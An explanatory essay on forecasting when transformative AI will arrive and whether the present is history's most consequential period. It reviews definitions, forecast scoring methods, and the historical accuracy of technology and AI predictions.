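# When Will Transformative AI Arrive, and Is This the Most Consequential Period in Human History?

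## What is being forecast, and what does "most consequential" mean?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasts of its arrival from researchers, forecasting platforms and AI companies range widely, from the next few years to the next century. A second debate, mostly among philosophers, is about whether people alive now live at the most important time in human history. Derek Parfit, an Oxford moral philosopher, claimed in 1984 and again in 2011 that they do. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) quotes the passages and disputes them. The claim is known as the hinge of history hypothesis, after Parfit's phrase. Advanced AI has since become one of the main reasons for believing it, so the two debates now tend to come up together. In both, people often disagree because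 they use the same words for different things.

### The milestones

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that in 2016 was about to make risks from AI a priority. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave it two definitions. The rough one is the comparison with the two revolutions. The detailed one is a list, and a system has to match only one item on it:

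- AI that could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size.
- AI that could do, at about the cost of a human employee, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself.

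Karnofsky concedes that neither definition strictly implies the other. This matters a good deal for forecasting a date, because a machine able to do most jobs would satisfy the list as soon as it existed, whereas the rough definition applies only if the world actually changes.

The bar for "transformative" AI is also higher than the word suggests. Open Philanthropy later found that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean something much smaller, on the scale of the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk. The industrial revolution was a bigger change than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars on the six measures of human empowerment and well-being that Open Philanthropy charted. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) proposes different labels for different sizes of change. AI is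 "narrowly transformative" if it permanently alters one domain, as nuclear weapons altered war, "transformative" if it has the reach of electricity, and "radically transformative" if it matches the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky's rough definition is at the radical end, so someone who has electricity in mind will reasonably name an earlier year.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, uses roughly this definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI more strictly, as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most such work. AGI would probably count as transformative on Karnofsky's list, but AI could also be transformative without being AGI, for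 example if it enormously sped up a few important sciences but was poor at everything else.

People disagree about whether AGI already exists. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. In November, Ethan Mollick defined AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* as AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual work a computer allows. Although this definition excludes physical work and most actual jobs, he judged Anthropic's newest model only "almost" there. Better models may not settle the disagreement. When a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, *Definitional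 alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes, both sides of the resulting dispute largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted.

Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked some respondents about this milestone and others about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ, since jobs consist of tasks and the two milestones ought to arrive at about the same time.

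In both cases, the survey told respondents to think of feasibility, not adoption. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless describe full automation of labour as coming later because employers have to adopt the machines first. The label "HLMI" can also mislead. In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it stood for machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, which is well short of every task.

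### How two forecasters can both be right

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages a forecast might be about. The first is capability, when some system can first do something, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when that capability is part of widely used products or workflows. The third is when society begins to change, with effects appearing at scale in productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

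Their example is a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Suppose that in 2030 a laboratory's staff have a system that does most office work as well as people do. Insurers, hospitals and tax offices then spend a decade rebuilding their procedures around it, and employment figures show no clear break until 2045. Both forecasters would be right, because the computer scientist predicted when the system would exist and the economist predicted when it would affect employment.

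Gaps of that length have a precedent. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI must be as slow, since software spreads over the internet and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. The user count is weaker evidence than it seems, because it measures how fast a capability can be deployed, while the electrification lag came between deployment and results. Their more interesting reason is that, unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI system might help with its own deployment.

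The date when a transformation becomes very hard to stop is separate from these, and it can come long before anyone can measure the transformation. Open Philanthropy suggests that the industrial revolution may have reached that point by 1810, with most of its effects still to come. Open Philanthropy's forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 is about developments that would more or less lock in the impact. People might not yet feel much of that impact in 2036.

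### Three readings of "most consequential"

A period can be the most consequential in the sense that life changes more in it than in any other. Historians can check this, at least roughly, using measures such as income, health and energy use. A period can qualify even if nobody chose the change or could have prevented it.

MacAskill instead measures the "influentialness" of a time by how much expected good a person can do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it for later use. In an earlier version of the argument, the 2019 post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he imagines someone who cares about the long-run future and has one more unit of resources to give to a like-minded person, who must spend it on direct work. If she would rather give it to a person living in 2026 than to one living in 2226, then 2026 is the more influential time.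 This measure depends on what people could do, even if they don't do it. MacAskill gives the example of someone in 1910 who knows what Hitler will become and has the chance to steer him away from politics, but doesn't take it. That person counts as highly influential despite having changed nothing.

Parfit's concern was that everything might be lost. He wrote of humanity's "most dangerous and decisive period", which it would survive if people acted wisely over the next few centuries. On this reading, a period is consequential if the long-run future depends on how it goes. People often confuse this claim about the next few centuries with a claim about this decade, which is far harder to defend.

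A period can be highly consequential on one reading and not on another. Suppose that tens of thousands of years ago, the last few hundred humans reached a fork in a valley. One path led to game and water, the other to a winter that would have killed them all, and they couldn't tell which was which. No moment in human history would have been more decisive. But the period would barely count on the first reading, because their way of life was the same before and after. It would also fail MacAskill's test, because nobody there could have turned extra effort into a better outcome. He makes the same point with a hunter-gatherer who could shape the whole human future but couldn't know it, and calls that person's time "pivotal" but not influential. Conversely, if incomes rose twentyfold in a century and daily life became unrecognisable, but the century would have ended in much the same place whatever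 anyone did, it would rank first for change without being decisive or influential.

*The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen, 2022) points out that MacAskill's and Parfit's versions of the hypothesis also differ over extinction. On MacAskill's version, people today are among the most influential of an astronomical number who will ever live. If that is true, humanity survives, so anyone who knew it to be true would see no urgency in reducing the risk of extinction this century. On Parfit's version, that risk is the reason for the urgency.

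### What makes a forecast reliable

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. One good test of a forecaster is calibration: of all the events she gives a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. Her forecasts also have to be informative. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell the wet days from the dry ones. A timeline that spreads its probability evenly over the next three centuries is uninformative in the same way.

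The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both qualities. For each event, take the probability $p$ that the forecaster gave, subtract the outcome $o$ (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the result. The score is the average over $N$ events:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Here are two invented forecasters' predictions for three invented events.

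| Event | Happened? | Bold forecaster | Squared error | Cautious forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bill passes this year | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 70% | 0.09 |
| A company ships a product by June | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Unemployment passes 6% by December | No | 95% | 0.9025 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.30 | | 0.14 |

The bold forecaster came closer on two events out of three but still did worse than a person who says 50% to everything, because a confident mistake adds a large penalty to the score. If unemployment had passed 6%, her score would have been 0.0025 and the cautious forecaster's 0.20. Changing one outcome reverses the ranking, so three events are too few for a reliable comparison.

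The main difficulty with dating transformative AI is that a single outcome cannot show whether a forecast gave the right probability. A forecast of 10% by 2036 will score 0.01 if the date passes without transformative AI and 0.81 if it arrives, but 10% could have been the right number in either case. Judging a forecast's accuracy takes many resolved cases, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of them among the field's chief weaknesses. The forecasting site Metaculus has a good record on the questions that have resolved, but Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event.

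Forecasters with no track record on a question can still take the outside view, which means predicting from how similar cases turned out, without modelling the case at hand. The cases they treat as similar are the reference class. Taking the inside view means reasoning from how the particular case works. For example, a family takes the inside view if it lists every step of installing its new kitchen and concludes that the work will take six weeks. If it instead asks its neighbours how long their kitchens took, it is taking the outside view, and will probably get a longer estimate.

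Karnofsky used both an outside view and an inside view in 2016. For the outside view, he observed that two transitions of the relevant size had occurred in about 10,000 years, one of them within roughly the last 300, and concluded that it would be a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented. He put much more weight on the inside view, which he formed by discussing recent progress and the remaining technical obstacles with a few AI researchers. He acknowledged that they were close friends and not a representative sample, and that most of the conversations had left no record. An outsider can dispute a reference class much more easily than they can check a private model of what remains to be solved.

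Bayes' rule gives a way to put the two together. It is simplest in terms of odds: a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds are those one gives a claim before considering some piece of evidence, and the Bayes factor is how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{Bayes factor}$$

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of AGI within ten years at 10%, and then a new model passes a hard test. She thinks there was a 60% chance of seeing this by now if AGI is that near, and a 10% chance if it is not. The Bayes factor is 6, so her odds rise from 1:9 to 6:9, and her probability rises to 40%. Someone who started at one in a million and applied the same factor would end up at about six in a million. The same evidence can therefore justify a large change in one person's forecast and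 almost none in another's, even when both do the arithmetic correctly.

### Why neither answer settles the other

If transformative AI arrives soon, the present becomes a strong candidate for the period of greatest change, more or less by definition. It may also become the most decisive period. MacAskill describes a view, which he associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that whoever controls the first greater-than-human AI could fix their values in place for the rest of history. But someone who starts out thinking it extremely improbable that they live at the hinge of history has some reason to doubt a forecast that implies they do.

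Even if we knew for certain when transformative AI would arrive, the claim that this is the most consequential period in history could still be false. A later transition might matter more. The period would also fail MacAskill's test, however much changed during it, if people's actions made little difference to the outcome or if they understood too little to improve it. The claim could also be true with transformative AI a thousand years away, if nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens make these the centuries in which humanity either destroys itself or learns not to. MacAskill found only one argument that Parfit gave for the claim, in a 2015 talk, and it was about asteroids and the need to settle other planets.

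## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Nobody can score a forecast of transformative AI until its date has passed, so the closest evidence is the accuracy of earlier technology forecasts. People who have reviewed large collections of them report hit rates from 3% to 76%. Much of that spread comes from differences in scoring rules, such as whether a technology that arrives twenty years early counts as a success.

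### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967, the military strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations that they called very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) revisited the list. Eight judges from industry and universities independently rated each forecast from 1 (remarkable, and it happened) to 5 (what were they thinking?), according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

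About 45% of the forecasts passed. The judges gave some of their highest ratings to forecasts of business computer use and home satellite broadcasts, and some of their lowest to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. That statement is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser points to the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 are probabilities between 17% and 83%, so the hundred innovations on the main list should have been above 83%. If they gave each one 90%, their Brier score was about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each one 50%. Most of that shortfall came from overconfidence,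 since the same list with a probability of 45% for every item would have scored just under 0.25.

Accuracy also varied widely between fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, against fewer than half in other fields. Albright attributes this to the fact that computing power was already rising and its cost already falling in 1967, so a forecaster could simply extend the trend. An observation by the economist John Kay (1998) in *The future is not what it used to be* suggests another explanation. Someone in 1966 who projected the past pace of change forward would have expected far more progress than occurred in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics. A forecast that something will exist by 2000 counts as right even if it arrives in 1975, so forecasts about a field that moves faster than anyone expects will score well whether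 or not the forecasters understood its timing.

### Right by the deadline, or right about the date

A stricter rule helps to separate these explanations. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 2000, an event predicted for 2010 had to happen between 2007 and 2013, and one predicted for 2020 had to happen between 2014 and 2026.

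Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38–39% of the time. For forecasts eleven or more years ahead, the rate was 14%, even though the rule allows distant forecasts a wider margin. Fye and colleagues left out the few forecasts that looked more than 20 years ahead, so their study can't show how much worse accuracy gets beyond that. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest. Fye and colleagues could not explain this from their own data, but the rule counts early arrivals as misses, so fast progress alone can't be the reason. That gives Albright's explanation some support.

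A study co-authored by Carie Mullins tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only two, time horizon and method, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. In a related study that Mullins carried out for the US Defense Department in 2012, forecasters who extrapolated quantitative trends did better on timing than those who relied on opinion, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

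*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the most encouraging result for long-range forecasts. Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts about the year 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a military thriller. Ten senior US Army technologists scored the forecasts they felt competent to judge on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), with partial credit allowed. The average score was 0.76. It was 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information, and 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles.

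This is more than five times the rate that Fye and colleagues found, but Kott and Perconti used a different criterion. They counted a forecast as entirely true if a working system had passed its tests, gone on sale or entered even experimental use anywhere in the world by 2020. Suppose a forecaster in 1995 expected robot scout vehicles by 2020 and the first ones appeared in 2003. Kott and Perconti's assessors would count that forecast as entirely true. Under the 30% rule it would clearly be a miss, because the vehicles would have had to appear between mid-2012 and mid-2027. Their result is therefore somewhat reassuring about forecasts that a technology will exist by a certain year, but it doesn't help much with predicting the year it will arrive.

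The 0.76 score is probably too high even as a measure of whether the predicted technologies came to exist. Kott and Perconti reasonably discarded statements too vague to judge, but this left the better-specified forecasts. They also removed caveats, so "possible if the research succeeds" became a flat prediction, and forecasters could get full credit for something they had only half expected. Their list includes one forecast that electromagnetic guns would operate on aerial gunships and another that no ground or air platform would have them. These can't both be true, so one had a good chance of scoring whatever happened. The assessors also judged the forecasts two years before the deadline.

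Kott and Perconti do not say how well an uninformed guesser would have done, and almost nobody who scores forecasts does. One small study they cite allows the comparison. In 1981, researchers took 18 scenarios for mental health care, of which forecasters expected nine to happen and nine not to. By 2011, the forecasters had been right about 13 of them, or 72%, which is similar to the military result. Someone tossing a coin for each scenario would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

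### Kurzweil and the science fiction writers

The scoring matters even more with individual futurists. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting accelerating technological change, has claimed an accuracy of 86%. The figure counts 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. One article that repeated the claim cited a list of his predictions on Wikipedia. Dan Luu, a software engineer, scored that list and got 7%.

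Two other projects scored the predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. Of his predictions for 2009, about as many were rated true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Of those for 2019, 52% were rated false, and false or weakly false predictions outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, rates this record between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu objects that "weakly true" predictions are usually false as written, and that Karnofsky gives them too much credit.

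Karnofsky also commissioned a test of predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. He chose them because they had thought about the future but were not famous for having got it right. The research firm Arb went through about a third of their nonfiction and scored every prediction it could find. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky's percentages leave out ambiguous cases and near-misses, and the third column gives the percentages with these counted as wrong.

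| | All predictions | Near-misses count as wrong | Technology only | Difficult ones only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 35% | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 40% | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 28% | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Some long-range forecasts have been impressively accurate. In 1964 Isaac Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, with a crewed expedition in preparation, and that people would read documents and books on their telephone screens. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

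But most of these predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Of the 389 predictions that Arb could mark right or wrong, only 18 were difficult, concerned technology and had a definite date. The three writers got 11 of those right, which is respectable, but 18 predictions from three people are little evidence of how well anyone can predict when a technology will arrive.

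Luu's sample was Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and none of those he could score got more than 10% of their predictions right. Michio Kaku, a physicist, got 3% on the part of his 1997 book that Luu read. Patrick Dixon, a business author, got 8 out of 79 on one chapter of a 1998 book. Luu marked strictly. Dixon predicted that the internet would let thousands of amateur disc jockeys broadcast from their garages and bedrooms. Many judges would have called this one of the best predictions in the book, but Luu marked it wrong because the real number was much larger.

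Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly because they use the record to answer different questions. Karnofsky asks whether claims about the distant future deserve any attention. He accepts that past futurists were overconfident, but for his purpose a forecaster who is right about half the time on hard questions is good enough. Luu asks whether the forecasters' methods work, so he looks at the reasons behind their correct forecasts. Dixon, for example, correctly expected home workers to back up their data online, but his reason was that a hard disk would fill more than a thousand floppy disks, when tape and larger portable disks were already on sale. A forecast that is right for a bad reason gives little reason to trust the next one made the same way. On the narrower question of dates, Luu's reading seems closer to the evidence.

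His positive advice is less well supported. Luu thinks the accurate forecasters were those with deep knowledge of their field, such as Microsoft's leaders in the early 1990s and the programmer Steve Yegge, who got 4.5 out of 9 on predictions mostly five to ten years ahead. But Luu found these people from memory and admits that this could bias the comparison. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. Specific expertise made no difference to accuracy, and general technical expertise made little. Wise also found that people were significantly worse at predicting the effects of a technology than at predicting the technology itself. This is discouraging for forecasts of transformative AI, which Karnofsky roughly defines by its effects.

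### Famous mistakes

Most people know about past forecasts through individual blunders, which include both overestimates and underestimates. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler expected people to colonise the ocean floor long before 2000. He noted that a General Electric scientist had already kept a hamster alive underwater in a box with a membrane that drew air from the water. For several decades, American forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

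Other forecasters underestimated progress. Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, whatever crash programmes anyone began. When this did not happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". Steve Ballmer of Microsoft said there was "no chance" of the iPhone gaining any significant market share, though he had access to as much information about the industry as almost anyone. The success of wireless telephony surprised even some of its inventors and promoters, according to *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*. According to the Big Issue, Asimov's story in which nobody would ever climb Everest appeared seven months after Hillary and Tenzing had reached the top.

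It is unclear whether forecasters overall tend to predict developments too early or too late. The forum post *Futurism's Track Record* gives its author's impression that futurists are fairly good at judging what is feasible but often expect it too soon. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil expected that by 2011 medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016, he had moved the date to 2029. But Fye and colleagues, using a broader sample, found that forecasts were too late as often as too early. The difference may be that people who expect a lot to happen soon are more likely to become known as futurists.

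Anecdotes can't show how accurate long-range forecasts have been, because people repeat the funny or uncanny ones and forget the dull ones. Around 2000, the magazine Invention & Technology reviewed predictions that Hudson Maxim, an explosives inventor, had published a century earlier, and found most of them close to the truth. It would have had less reason to publish an article about a forgotten inventor with an average record. Forecasters can also be selective about their own records. Someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 20 right is 4% accurate, but can seem very convincing by publicizing only those 20.

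Vague wording makes the selection easier. Kaku often wrote that something "may" happen, which no outcome can contradict, and Luu did not score such statements. Toffler asked readers to put "probably" or "in my opinion" in front of every "will". John Naisbitt's *Megatrends* reads well as a general picture of where things were going, but Luu found only one concrete prediction in the part he read, and it was wrong.

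A perfect record can also be uninformative. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his public bets, mostly by finding people with extravagant opinions and betting against them. This shows good judgement about which bets to take, but the strategy will never identify a major change before it is obvious. Hit rates also omit technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, because failing to foresee a weapon can harm an army as much as expecting one that never arrives.

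### Why the error grows with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, avoided both vague wording and human judges by testing forecasts of costs. They took yearly figures for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, Japanese beer and many industrial chemicals. For each one, they used a method called hindcasting, in which they picked a past date, forecast later costs from the previous six years of data, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Repeating this from every possible starting year gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

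Their model is a random walk with drift. If $y_t$ is the logarithm of a technology's cost in year $t$, then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the drift, the average change per year, and $n_t$ is a random shock whose typical size is $K$. The drift is downward, so costs tend to fall, but the shocks have lasting effects. After an unusually bad year, costs do not tend to return to the old trend line, and the next year's change starts from the new, higher level.

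Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from $m$ past yearly changes and predicts the cost $\tau$ years ahead. The expected squared error, in logarithms, is then roughly

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from the shocks, which accumulate year after year. The second comes from error in the forecaster's estimate of the drift, and the effect of that error grows with every year of the forecast. More past data shrinks only the second term, so even a forecaster who knew the true drift would make larger errors over longer periods.

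In the real data, good years tended to follow good years, and bad years tended to follow bad ones. This made the squared errors about twice as large as the simple formula implies, so Farmer and Lafond added a correction. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the corrected model predicted.

In 2013, for example, solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. The price had been falling by about 10% a year, the typical shock was 0.15, and the data covered 33 years of changes. With these numbers, the corrected formula gives the following forecasts, in 2013 dollars.

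| Years ahead | Middle forecast | 95% range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.00 | 1.8 |
| 10 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.26 | 17 |
| 20 | $0.11 | $0.01 to $1.07 | 93 |

After ten years, the range extends from 4.2 times below the middle forecast to 4.2 times above it. If prices fall 10% a year, that is 14 years' worth of progress, so a forecaster who predicted the year panels would reach $0.30 could easily be wrong by more than a decade. Predicting that prices would fall was much safer, since Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 at only about 5%.

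It was easier to predict when transistors would reach a given price than when solar panels would. On a logarithmic scale, the cost of transistors fell about five times as fast, while their typical shock, 0.24, was less than twice as large. The same formula gives transistors a wider ten-year price range, a factor of 9.5 either side of the forecast, but at their faster pace this amounts to only four or five years of progress. That may be part of the reason forecasts about computing have done comparatively well. Rapid improvement does not guarantee accurate forecasts, since technologies that improved faster generally had noisier costs as well.

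Production data does not seem to make cost forecasts much more accurate. Wright's law predicts a technology's cost from the total number of units ever made, while another method extrapolates the trend in cost over time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods and finds that their forecasts usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount.

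Farmer and Lafond's results probably make progress look somewhat more predictable than it is. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs showed no significant improvement over the whole record, which nobody making a forecast at the time could have known. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost was rising faster than that of any other technology in the set. Costs also tended to fall more slowly than forecast when the forecast looked more than eleven years ahead, although there were fewer such cases. The method works only for a technology that already has a price. In 1950 a forecaster could have extended the cost curve of aluminium, but communications satellites had no cost curve to extend.

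## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

Twentieth-century forecasters were more accurate about computers than about most technologies, but the best-known forecasts of human-level AI gave dates that were much too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist who had helped write one of the first AI programs, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Simon's deadline passed in 1985, and Minsky's, though vaguer, had passed by about 2000 on any normal reading.

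People more often quote a bolder forecast. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky later disputed the quotation, according to Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), a list of 29 people's failed predictions. The list leaves out successes, so it can't show how often such predictions fail, and some of its entries are debatable. For example, it includes Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who had only named the date he thought most likely. A forecaster can do that and still think AI will probably arrive at some other time.

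Simon and Minsky may also have been unusually optimistic for their field. In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie published a survey in which 63 researchers estimated how long human-level machines would take. Most chose fifty years or more. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI timelines, concludes in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* that Michie's respondents were not much more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys. Michie's survey apparently offered no option between twenty and fifty years, so someone who expected a wait of 35 years had to give an answer that was off by at least 15. Still, the fifty-year answers pointed to 2023, which was a rather good forecast if AGI has arrived since then or soon will.

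### Ninety-five predictions

The best-known study of AI timelines is more discouraging. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* analysed 95 predictions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, had paid two people to collect. Armstrong explains in *AI timeline prediction data* that he reduced each prediction to a single date, using the date given or, for a range, the midpoint. Some statements required judgement. A prediction made in 2000 that AI would arrive "within thirty years" becomes 2030 if read as an end date and 2015 if read as a range. One of the 95 predictions was Armstrong's own, from 2007, which put AI in 2207. He counted it as a non-expert prediction and no longer stood by it.

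Armstrong and Sotala found that experts' predictions contradicted each other considerably and closely resembled both non-experts' predictions and past predictions that had already failed. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

This clustering is worrying if people say "about twenty years" whenever they are asked. Suppose human-level AI will arrive in 2040. A good forecaster would have said 75 years in 1965, 50 years in 1990 and 28 years in 2012. If everyone said twenty each time, their answers would carry no information about the date. But the cluster alone can't show that they did. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a reanalysis of a corrected version of the data, only six of the predictions came from before 1980, so the cluster mostly reflects what people thought over the following three decades, and those six probably predicted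 AI sooner than the later ones did.

The comparison with failed predictions has a similar weakness. Armstrong and Sotala compared the failed predictions with the whole collection, which included the failed ones. As AI Impacts points out, this comparison does not test whether newer predictions resemble older ones. A prediction also had to be fairly short-range to have failed by 2012, so the failed group left out any older predictions that set a distant date.

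The collection probably leans towards early dates too. AI Impacts found that people who make public statements about AI expect it sooner than similar people who answer surveys, and that AGI researchers expect it sooner than other AI researchers. Armstrong and Sotala also seem to have entered Michie's whole survey as one prediction, so his 63 respondents together got the same weight as a single enthusiast. But the data don't support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to see it. If they did, older people would predict shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was only −0.017.

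Even if all these criticisms are correct, the experts still disagree with one another. If one expert predicts 2030 and another 2100, at least one of them will be wrong by 35 years or more, whenever AI arrives. Experts also did no better than anyone else, which is unsurprising because people usually become good at forecasting through feedback, and by 2012 nobody had received any on a thirty-year prediction made in 1990.

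### Forecasts of test results

Forecasters can get feedback on their predictions about specific AI capabilities over the next few years. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included experts on AI and other threats to humanity, and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the tournament rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

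By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The table gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
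| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it by more than the experts did. All four results reflect the same general improvement in language models. If we treat them as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts' view of AI by only between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the four results were independent.

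The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies, so they were not simply cautious about all technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, and they greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, and even the median of everyone's forecasts did not clearly outperform it.

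People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, asked its readers and followers to predict the year-end values of various measures. The 421 respondents were mostly junior AI professionals, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

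| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
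| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

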